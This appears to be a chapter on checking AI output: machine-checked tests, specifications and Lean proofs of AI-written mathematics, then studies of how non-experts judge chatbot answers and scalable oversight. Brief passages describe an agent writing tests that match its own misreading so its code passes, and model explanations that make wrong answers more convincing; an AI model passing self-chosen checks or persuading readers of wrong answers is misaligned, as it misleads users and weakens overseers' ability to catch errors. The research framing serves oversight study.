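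## Tests, specifications and proofs that a machine can check

Testing by hand is slow, as the Romanian teacher found, and users have to repeat it after every change. Once somebody has written a test as code, a computer can rerun it in a fraction of a second.

Machine checking also lets people rely on a program they cannot read. The machine compares the program with a specification, a statement of what the program should do, and the user has to understand only the specification. How far the user can trust the result depends on how many cases the specification covers and whether it correctly describes what the program should do.

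### From one example to every input

Lahiri arranges such statements on a scale. Suppose someone asks for a program that removes duplicates, and wants to keep only the numbers that occur once. The simplest statement is a test, such as that the program should return [1, 3, 4] when given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. Anyone can write that down, and a coding agent can turn it into code. But passing the test guarantees the right result only for that list, since a program that always returned [1, 3, 4] would also pass.

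It also matters who chose the expected output. An agent that takes "remove duplicates" to mean keeping one copy may write a test that expects [1, 2, 3, 4], and its program will then pass that test. The user learns little from an agent's report that all its tests pass until they have looked at some of the inputs and outputs.

A condition on the result covers lists that nobody thought to try. Lahiri gives two for this request: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. The program can check both each time it runs. If it has kept a copy of the 2, the first condition fails and the program can stop instead of returning a wrong list. A user who had tried only [5, 6, 7] would find out about the error the first time a list with a repeat came in, but by then the program is in use and somebody may be waiting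 for the result.

A program verifier tries to show in advance that no input can break a condition. For example, a function that gives a number's distance from zero returns −x if x is negative and x otherwise, and the condition is that the result is never negative. The verifier treats x as unknown and checks both branches. If x is negative, −x is positive. Otherwise, the function returns x itself, which is not negative. There are no other cases, so the condition holds for every whole number. Loops are harder because the number of repetitions is unknown, and somebody usually has to supply a fact that stays true after each round. FlowCheck also covers every route through a function without running it, but it addresses only the narrower question of which values a click changes.

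Special-purpose languages are at the far end of the scale, because a description written in one is complete enough for software to generate the code. One such language, 3D, describes the layout of binary messages that computers send each other. A compiler turns the description into a parser, a program that reads incoming messages and rejects malformed ones, and proves that the parser matches the description and uses memory safely. People therefore don't have to read the parser, but someone still has to know whether the description is right.

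| Kind of statement | What success guarantees | What it demands of the user |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Right results for the inputs tried | Some inputs with their correct outputs |
| Conditions checked at each run | The program detects any result that breaks a condition | Conditions that make sense for every input, and a decision about what happens when one fails |
| Specification proved in advance | No permitted input can break the conditions | Conditions in a formal language, and often help with the proof |
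| Special-purpose language | The generated code matches the description | A complete description, in a field that has such a language |

A project can use several of these methods at once. A shop might prove that the function that calculates prices is correct and only test the page that displays them.

### The specification an empty list can meet

A specification can be wrong by being too strict or too loose. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it rejects no correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects all incorrect behaviour. A test that demanded [4, 3, 1] from the duplicates program would be unsound for a user who doesn't care about the order, because it would reject the correct answer [1, 3, 4].

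Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, describe what a user wants as a set of programs, since many different programs would do. Let U be the set the user would accept and S the set that meets the specification. Then the specification is

sound if U ⊆ S, and complete if S ⊆ U,

where ⊆ means that every program in the first set is also in the second. Only when both hold does passing the check amount to doing what the user wanted. Councilman and colleagues expect S to be the larger set in practice, because people leave things out. Someone who asks for a new file at a certain location may not mention what it should contain or who should own it.

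Lahiri's best example concerns a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. GPT-4 wrote a specification for it in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It had two conditions, where a and b are the lists:

- if x is in the result, then x is in a and x is in b;
- no element appears in the result twice.

Expert reviewers labelled this specification "strong". For the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], the correct result [2, 3] meets both conditions. An empty list also meets them, because it has no elements that could be missing from a or b or appear twice. A program that always returned an empty list could therefore be proved to meet the specification.

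The repair is to replace "implies" with "if and only if":

x is in the result ⇔ x is in a and x is in b.

The condition now works in both directions. Since 2 is in both lists, it has to be in the result, so the empty list fails.

An automatic check found the fault that the reviewers had missed. It starts from an input with a known correct output, spoils the output in various ways, and counts how many of the spoiled versions the specification rejects. With four spoiled outputs for the lists above, the count would go like this:

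| Output | Original conditions | With "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|
| [2, 3] (correct) | accepted | accepted |
| [2, 3, 4] | rejected | rejected |
| [2, 2, 3] | rejected | rejected |
| [2] | accepted | rejected |
| [] | accepted | rejected |

Both versions accept the correct output, so they are sound on this test. The original rejects half of the spoiled outputs, and the repaired version rejects all of them. In the full evaluation, the method found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two with contradictions caused by copying and pasting.

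A perfect score still depends on which spoiled outputs one tries. The repaired version also accepts [3, 2], which is a fault if the user wants to keep the original order. Djinnlang, the language that requires a proof that only one output is possible, would reject the specification because it allows more than one. Even Lahiri's two conditions for removing duplicates allow a wrong output. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the output [1, 1, 3, 4] meets both, although it contains a new duplicate.

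### Who can confirm the statement

With a proof, the user no longer has to trust the program or the model that wrote it. They still have to trust that the proved statement matches what they want, and a machine cannot confirm that for them. Lahiri notes that code can be tested against a specification, but only the user can say whether the specification is right. The automatic check above also started from an output that somebody already knew to be correct.

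Councilman and colleagues try to make formal specifications readable for people who cannot program. Their system, Astrogator, works with Ansible, a language for setting up and managing many computers at once. A formal query states what the user wants in a language close to English but with a fixed meaning. The user confirms the query, and Astrogator checks the generated code against it.

One task in the evaluation shows the kind of fault this can catch. The code had to set a named value in a computer's settings file, and some versions looked for a line starting with "key" when they should have looked for "key=". Those versions could overwrite a setting called "keys". They would work on any computer without such a setting, so a user who tried one on their own machine might never notice the fault.

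On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. Rejecting a correct program does little harm, since a model can write another in seconds. These percentages do not measure whether ordinary users notice when a query is wrong, which is harder to find out.

Users who cannot read a formal statement can still judge the outputs it allows. A user doesn't need to know Dafny to see that an empty list is the wrong answer for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. A tool could search for odd outputs that a specification permits and show them to the user, much as TiCoder shows users tests that split its candidate programs. Like TiCoder, it would work best for small functions.

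### What models have specified and proved

Models have been able to write useful specifications for some time. In research that Lahiri surveys, conditions written by models caught about one in eight of the real bugs in a large collection from Java projects, including some that an older tool, Daikon, had missed. Daikon infers conditions from a program's runs, so if the program is consistently wrong, the conditions may be wrong in the same way. A model can also use the description of what the program was meant to do.

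Later systems proved more. 3DGen (2025) used several AI agents to turn the prose of internet standards into descriptions in the 3D language, which gave verified parsers for 20 message formats, including the one computers use to look up web addresses. VeriStruct (2026) verified nearly all the functions in 11 modules for storing data, such as linked lists. Newer models can presumably do better, but these tasks were well suited to proof because a published standard or a textbook already defines the right behaviour. Lahiri considers it an open question what a good specification would look like for software that communicates with other systems or does several things at once.

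Companies also verify some code that people depend on every day. In July 2026 Lean FRO, which develops the proof checker Lean, noted a Microsoft report on using Lean to verify cryptographic code in SymCrypt, Microsoft's encryption library. Encryption is a good candidate because a public standard fixes the output exactly and a mistake can do serious harm. But a proof about outputs does not cover differences in timing that can reveal a password, unless the statement being proved mentions them.

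The largest machine-written proofs are in mathematics. In August 2026 Anthropic had a team of Claude agents write out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Mathematicians had known the theorem to be true since the 1990s, but a computer had never checked a complete proof. The agents finished in eleven days, and the result was 13 million lines long. People sometimes commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

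### What "checked in Lean" means

A proof checker such as Lean confirms mechanically that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones. Authors write the definitions, theorem and proof in Lean's language. A comparatively small program, the kernel, then checks the proof against fixed rules of logic. The result does not depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, or on whether anyone can understand it.

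Machine checking matters when a proof is too long to read. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers and related patterns. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the Lean proof has 17.4 million lines. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months.

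Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, explains what people still need to check. It gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as properly written, and the mistake would show only when somebody tried to prove it.

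A false statement at least cannot be proved. A statement weaker than the author intended, as with the common elements, is worse because it may be proved, and then nobody has a reason to check it again.

A short statement can also depend on a long list of definitions. In a recent AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, the statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blog's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the system proved the theorem with them. This is some reassurance, since a careless definition would often make such a theorem false, but it does not rule out a definition that made the theorem too easy to prove.

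Of roughly 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper proves an algebra conjecture that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. Someone who saw a paper and its Lean file together could easily assume that the file certified the paper.

Someone then has to run the checker. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He had also isolated the code from his files, because AI-written code might delete them.

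The checker can also have faults, and the post mentions one in Lean that could have let an invalid proof through. A tool called Comparator reduces several of these risks. According to its entry in Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies one file with the challenge and another with the solution, and lists the axioms, or unproved assumptions, that the proof may use. A proof that assumed its own conclusion would fail. Comparator can also run a second, separately written kernel, so that an error in one kernel is less likely to let an invalid proof through. People then have to read the challenge file and the definitions it depends on, but can leave checking the solution to the machine.

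### The Jacobian counterexample

Some results are so easy to check that hardly any of this is necessary. In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found with the AI model Claude Fable. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* (2026), the counterexample fitted into one social media post, which made it easy for other mathematicians to verify.

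The conjecture concerns maps that turn one point into another using polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, two different points that are close enough together never land on the same spot. The conjecture was that distant points never land on the same spot either, and that another polynomial map would always undo the first.

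Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) writes out the map. With x, y and z for the coordinates of the starting point, the new coordinates are

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. School algebra is enough to check the last coordinate. For the second point it is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0, and for the third it is −2 − 9/2 + 13/2 = 0. The determinant takes more work by hand, but software can calculate it immediately. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), an entry dated the day of the announcement, checks the whole example in Isabelle, another proof checker.

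As with the sudoku, finding the map was much harder than checking it, though this search was far harder than a sudoku's. The determinant of a typical map of this kind would have more than a thousand terms that depend on x, y and z, but for this map they all cancel. Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone would have found such a map by brute force.

The check shows that the conjecture is false but not why the map works. In his post, Tao mainly tries to explain this, but he still had no completely satisfying geometric reason for one of the steps. A mathematician who hopes to settle the two-dimensional case, which was still open, might need such an explanation, though the check is enough for someone who only wants to know whether the conjecture is true.

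### The Aaronson–Ambainis proof

Most proofs cannot be checked by substituting three points. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture asks how much faster quantum computers can be on random data. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the mathematics with a polynomial whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

The influence of a bit is the change in f when that bit flips, squared and averaged over all inputs. Flipping x₄ always changes f by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The influence of x₃ is 0.01. Flipping x₁ changes f by 0.2, but only in the half of cases where x₂ is 1, so its influence is 0.02. The influence of x₂ is also 0.02.

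The conjecture applies to polynomials with values between 0 and 1. It says that if such a polynomial has variance v and multiplies at most d bits together in any term, then some bit has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, no matter how many bits there are. A quantum computer's probability of answering "yes" is such a polynomial. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum computer by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential of those left, until the rest hardly matter. A quantum computer therefore couldn't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer queries to the data than an ordinary computer needs.

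Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, ran a non-public Anthropic model in its own research system. The system had a complete proof on the third day, and Lean accepted it. Four researchers who had recently proved a special case then read the proof, sent comments and began writing a shorter exposition.

When Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he had not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture, but he believed it because it had a Lean certificate and because human experts had gone through it and understood it. The two reasons support each other. Lean is much less likely than a person to overlook a gap in a long argument, and an attempted proof that Aaronson had blogged about in 2019 turned out to be wrong. The experts can recognise whether the theorem Lean checked is the conjecture they know, and can explain the ideas so that others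 may use them.

A month earlier, OpenAI had released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. This result had only the certificate. According to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), nobody appeared to have understood the proof yet. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help. If the certificate is for the right statement, other researchers can safely build on the result, but they may learn very little from it about how to solve the next problem.

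People can also misread a statement after a machine has confirmed it. When the Aaronson–Ambainis proof came out, a computer scientist told his 137,000 followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson pointed out that the theorem rules out only a kind of speed-up that he and Ambainis had never expected to exist. It doesn't affect the quantum method for factoring large numbers, for example, because that method relies on a repeating pattern rather than random data.

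### The Yang–Mills proof

OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists shows how much work it can take to confirm that a formal statement means what was intended. The theory describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined. OpenAI provided a proof in Lean, and a committee of five outside experts examined it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. A computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, but for them the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced".

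In early November, while comparing the definitions in the Lean code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, Douglas and colleagues found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was a bit too weak. It did not establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. In Lahiri's terms, the specification was incomplete. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The original construction was right, but Lean's acceptance of the original theorem's proof was not enough to show this.

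An automatic check could find the problem in the common-elements specification, and changing one symbol was enough to fix it. Judging the Yang–Mills statement required some of the few people in the world who know what the theory has to satisfy. The proof checker helps a reader without that knowledge a lot, because it leaves only a statement much shorter than the proof to judge, but the reader still has to rely on someone else to judge it.

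Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on. Lean could not have detected this, because a proof can use an idea correctly without recording where it came from.

### Questions without a statement to check

Nobody knows how to turn many questions into formal statements. Two examples are whether an author gives fair credit and whether a summary leaves out something important, which depends on who is reading it and why. Lahiri's scale also assumes that the person can recognise the right behaviour. If the teacher has not decided whether two classes may share a bus, a proof that the program handles shared buses as specified doesn't help her decide.

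Some questions are difficult because we lack facts. A verifier could prove that a payroll program multiplies hours by hourly pay for every employee, but the program would still pay the wrong amount if someone typed in the wrong hours. The diet of bison and broccoli is a more extreme case. One could define precisely what it would mean for the diet to benefit a population, but deduction alone cannot show whether it does.

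It often helps to separate the parts of an answer that a machine can check. A program can confirm that every quotation in a summary appears word for word in the original article, that the figures in a table add up, or that a recommended medicine is on a hospital's approved list. It cannot judge whether the quotations give a fair impression of the article, or whether the medicine is right for the patient.

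## Judging an answer in a subject one does not know

Labetalol is a drug for high blood pressure. In an experiment on how people judge chatbots, some participants saw an answer that gave the correct usual starting dose, 100 mg twice a day, while others saw an answer that gave 500 mg. Both answers had the same layout and tone and ended by advising the reader to consult a professional. The Romanian teacher could find a wrong birth date by trying out her application, but a reader should not test a dose by taking it. A reader who knows no pharmacology has to rely on the answer, its explanation, any sources provided with it and search results.

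### How often people check

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, ran that experiment after surveying 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. In the May 2025 survey, 81% said they had received at least one false or inaccurate answer in the past 30 days. Only 39 people said they never checked answers, and only 14 said they always did. Respondents mostly checked by looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources or reading what other people had said on the subject. Few compared several chatbots or asked the chatbot how confident it was.

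About 95% of survey respondents were at least somewhat confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy. But people can report only the errors they notice, so the survey cannot measure how many they missed.

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 368,644 exchanges from real conversations in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied. The chatbot appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of its answers, but wrote out a web address in only 1.33%. Users asked for support or disputed the answer 28.7% of the time. They may have checked more often than that, because the records don't show clicks or searches elsewhere. Some of what counts as checking is also weak, because a user who types "Are you sure?" is asking the same system that made the claim.

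### Labels that show confidence or sources

A factuality indicator is a label or note shown with an answer and meant to help people judge whether it is true. It may give the system's confidence, as a word or a percentage, or show where the information came from. Warren and colleagues tested several kinds on 5,151 people. Each person studied one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of the drug labetalol. Half the versions of the answer were wrong. Both right and wrong answers appeared with high-confidence labels in some versions and low-confidence labels in others.

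On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63. Some people also saw a statement of high or low confidence, which was unrelated to whether the answer was correct. They rated high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62, so stated confidence affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

A careful reader could have caught some of the errors, including the one in the physics answer. A force of 4 newtons pushes a 2-kilogram block, and the wrong answer multiplied the two numbers to get an acceleration of 8 metres per second squared. By that rule, the same push would make a heavier block speed up more. A reader could notice that this contradicts everyday experience, but the dose contains no similar clue.

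The differences between kinds of indicator were small, and they disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. Participants saw only a screenshot and had no decision to make, so an accurate label might help more in real use. But users would also need to know what the label meant. In interviews with eight chatbot users, some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was correct, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, which would give a user reason not to check it.

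### Why simple deference is hard to beat

Simple deference means accepting every answer a system gives. It takes no effort or skill, so any method of judging answers should do better, but such methods often don't.

Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A reader catches 5 of the 10 errors, which is good for someone who doesn't know the subject, but also rejects 9 of the 90 right answers. The reader ends up with 86 right answers, 81 accepted and 5 corrected, but would have had 90 by accepting everything.

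In general, if the system is right on a share p of the questions, and the reader catches a share c of its errors and rejects a share r of its right answers, the reader's score is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)c.

This is higher than p only if

c / r > p / (1 − p).

If a system is right half the time, a reader helps by rejecting answers as long as they reject wrong ones more often than right ones. If the system is right 90% of the time, the reader must be more than nine times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, and at 99%, more than ninety-nine times. As systems improve, a reader whose skill stays the same eventually does harm by rejecting more right answers than wrong ones.

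The score counts all mistakes equally, though. If following a wrong answer does ten times as much damage as rejecting a right one, accepting everything leads to 10 × 10 = 100 units of damage, compared with 5 × 10 + 9 = 59 for the reader who scored 86. Rejecting an answer may also just mean looking further, which takes only time. Deference is therefore the baseline for how often a person is right, but someone deciding about a medicine may have good reason to accept a lower score.

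### An early success

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) reported an encouraging result in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge systems more capable than themselves. To study it before such systems existed, the researchers chose tasks on which a model did better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Participants could get help only from the model, and the researchers then checked their performance against known answers.

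One task used difficult exam questions with four options. In the other, people had five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words, too little time to read it all. They could chat with the model as much as they liked.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, in its best set-up | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People chatting with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
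| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did better than the model alone and better than they did without it. On the exam questions, they learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked it about definitions before showing it the whole question. They also asked it separately whether each option was true or false, restarting the conversation each time to see whether its answers contradicted each other. On the stories, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and then looked for it in the text.

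The figures come from four people per task. Bowman and colleagues left out the best participant in each group, who had beaten the model without help. Participants also saw the right answer after every question, so they could learn which tactics worked. A reader with a real question usually can't do this. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy. On exam questions where the group's combined vote was 99% confident, the highest the scale allowed, it was right 81% of the time.

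### Where the gains came from

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias* and found that cross-examining the model may have mattered less than it seemed. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. Participants did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a repeat of the study with a stronger model.

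A person working with a model could outscore both the model and the person alone by answering the questions they know and deferring to the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the others, for a score of about 55, while a model scores 60. If the person answers the 40 and copies the model on the other 60, where it gets 36 right, the pair scores 76. The pair does better because the person knows things the model doesn't, but the person never has to judge an unfamiliar answer. The advantage also disappears as models improve. If the model scores 95, with 57 of those other 60 right, and the person is mistaken about 4 of the 40, the pair scores 93, which is worse than the model alone.

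The transcripts cannot prove that people did this, since hard questions also lead to longer conversations. Even if they did, that would not explain the results of the reading task, where nobody knew the story beforehand and the number of messages made no difference. In that task, people could check answers by looking for the model's quotations in the text, which they could not do with the exam questions.

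Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people chatted with an OpenAI model from 2023 that was right 75% of the time on its own. People scored 69% with its help, significantly worse than if they had always accepted its answers. Another group also saw the model's arguments for both answers and scored 73%, which was not significantly different from 75%.

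People had much more time in the main experiment. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers worked on 48 questions each. They first estimated the probability of each answer, then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also got six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. Everyone then spent about 20 minutes per question looking for evidence online, without AI, and gave a final estimate.

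GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly. People who had only its answer scored 74%, and those who also had the research questions scored 73%. Experts later reviewed the research questions for the cases GPT-4 got wrong, and thought only 39% of them were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

After doing research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose more when the answer was right, so the research helped somewhat. But many treated finding nothing that contradicted the answer as confirmation. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct.

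Finding no error in an answer can be a reason to trust it more. How much more depends on how likely the search was to expose an error. Suppose a reader thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, and a search would expose one wrong answer in five and never contradict a right one. Finding nothing should then raise that estimate only to 79%. If the search would expose four wrong answers in five, finding nothing should raise it to 94%. A person who doesn't know the subject has trouble telling which kind of search they have done.

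Recchia and colleagues tested only two simple forms of help, with a model that is now old. More elaborate methods may work better, but the researchers knew of no published test in which human judges using such a method did better than people simply shown a leading model's own answer.

### Measuring whether errors can be caught

A better model makes fewer errors, but a reader may find the remaining ones harder to spot. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) separates accuracy from error verifiability, which it defines as how much the reasoning or explanation a model shows helps a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

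Counting correct judgements would not measure this, because someone who accepts everything from a system that is right 90% of the time makes 90% of their judgements correctly. Zhu and colleagues therefore ask for a judgement of each answer without its justification and another with it. They sort the answers into four groups:

- wrong answers accepted without the justification
- wrong answers rejected without it
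- right answers accepted without it
- right answers rejected without it

The measure is the average share of correct judgements once the justification is visible, with each group counting equally:

v = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) / 4.

Someone who accepts every answer scores 0 in both groups of wrong answers and 1 in both groups of right ones, so v is 0.5 out of a possible 1, the same as for random guessing.

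Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on five collections of questions, two in mathematics and three mainly about facts. The most accurate models tended to score among the lowest for verifiability, and OLMo2-7B, a small model, often scored highest. The models' verifiability scores differed mostly on wrong answers. The researchers also followed two small models through successive stages of training. Accuracy on school arithmetic rose by as much as 56 percentage points, while verifiability hardly changed. Training one of the models on preferred answers reduced the share of correct judgements from 72% to 60% on the wrong answers that had fooled judges from the start.

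Part of the gap between models may come from the questions. A strong model's errors are on the hardest questions, where anyone would struggle to spot a mistake, and sorting the answers into groups only partly corrects for this. The judges were also language models. On 40 mathematics problems, their verdicts agreed moderately well with those of 19 students, but the students had passed a mathematics test, so they had some knowledge of the subject. The students judged 84% of the answers correctly without the justifications and 81% with them.

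Rewriting the justifications in simpler or better organised language did not reliably help, and neither did wording answers as uncertain where the model's confidence was low. Models were often confident when they were wrong, so adding doubt to every answer worked about as well as adding it only to the low-confidence ones.

New information helped more. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare an answer with alternative answers to the same question and rewrite the justification to point out any disagreement. This raised the score by 0.02 to 0.08 for all three small models tested. It did not work reliably for factual questions, because a model can repeat the same false claim each time. For those questions, the score rose by 0.03 to 0.09 when a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones, though someone with access to a stronger model could have asked it the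 question directly.

### Explanations, sources and passages

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured the separate effects of explanations and links to sources in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people factual questions with two possible answers, along with answers from an imaginary AI system that was right half the time.

| Added to the answer | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
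|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People agreed so often with the wrong answers partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the changes between rows are more informative. An explanation made people agree more whether the answer was right or wrong, so it increased overreliance, the acceptance of wrong output. Links made people agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, even though people opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time.

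More people look at evidence when it is easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun et al., 2026), 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims, with two pieces of evidence one click away on the same screen. Nearly two thirds opened both pieces for every claim, and only three people never opened any. They accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones. Explanations in ordinary language made no significant difference to these rates, but people were more likely to open all the evidence when they had no explanation. However, the instructions said that the evidence was reasonably reliable, which readers usually have to work out for themselves.

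Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. For example, one article reported that feeding the predators of a rare grouse had cut attacks on nests from 53% to 22%, but a wrong version gave a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in sightings of predators. To compare ways of checking, the researchers gave one group the whole article, another the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third an explanation by another AI of why the answer was correct or not.

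| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judged correctly | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Accepted the answer | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (implied) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |
| Right answers rejected (implied) | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows can be calculated from the two above them, assuming exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. Every group scored higher than the 70% they would have got by accepting every answer, because the article contained the answer and people had a way to reach it. Overall scores did not differ significantly, but people with the AI explanation missed far more errors. They also did significantly worse than people who had the whole text on answers that summarised several parts of an article.

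The best aid therefore depends on how accurate the system is. If it were right 95% of the time and readers behaved in the same way, those with the AI explanation would judge about 95 of 100 answers correctly, no better than if they had accepted every answer. They would miss 3 of the 5 errors. Those with the three paragraphs would miss only 1 error, but would reject about 15 right answers. They could avoid most of those rejections by checking the whole article whenever the paragraphs didn't seem to support the answer.

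*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people who had no text in which to look up the answer, using questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Half the answers they judged were wrong. With the answer alone, people judged 54% correctly, compared with 58% when an explanation in favour of the answer was added, and 60% with either arguments for and against it or the model's full reasoning.

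Palod and colleagues' results are less clear than their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw a summary of the model's reasoning also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw the answer alone. Among those who said they couldn't solve the problem, the full reasoning did slightly better than the two-sided arguments. Each group had only 25 people. At the rates in the study, even with these aids, readers would have done better than by accepting every answer only if the system was right less than about 65% of the time.

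People could not reliably tell which explanations helped them judge answers correctly. They most often called the one-sided explanation helpful. When they found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged only 56% correctly. In another small test, explanations also raised confidence more than understanding. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how a model would answer related questions. When people saw the model's explanations, their confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%.

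An outsider has the most trouble noticing what an answer leaves out. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists judged answers about their own papers. One answer described how engineers tested an array of microphones before putting it into service. A specialist in language models thought the answer lacked detail, while the scientist recognised that it omitted the main test, from which the team had learned most of its lessons, and so got the order of events wrong. Even the scientists missed some invented details and faulty citations until they had a list of error types to look for.

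### What a reader can do

The first step is to read the question carefully and write down an answer, or at least what a good answer must contain, before looking at the machine's. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which 77 people worked with a model that researchers had supplied with plausible misinformation. Participants who relied on the model less took care to understand the task first, while those who relied on it more tended to skip that step and copy whole paragraphs. A reader who already knows the answer should give weight to that knowledge. Such knowledge probably accounted for part of the success in Bowman's experiment.

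Next, it helps to consider how serious a mistake would be. In a pub quiz, it is sensible to accept the answer from a system that is nearly always right, and acting on half-informed doubts will probably lower the score. Checking is worth the time when a wrong answer could injure someone or lose a court case.

If the answer should be in a document, the reader can ask for the exact sentence that supports it, then find that sentence in the original. People did this successfully with the stories, and the three paragraphs in the study by Irons and colleagues served the same purpose. It also helps to read the surrounding paragraphs, which may contain an exception. If an answer combines several parts of a document, reading the whole document is safer.

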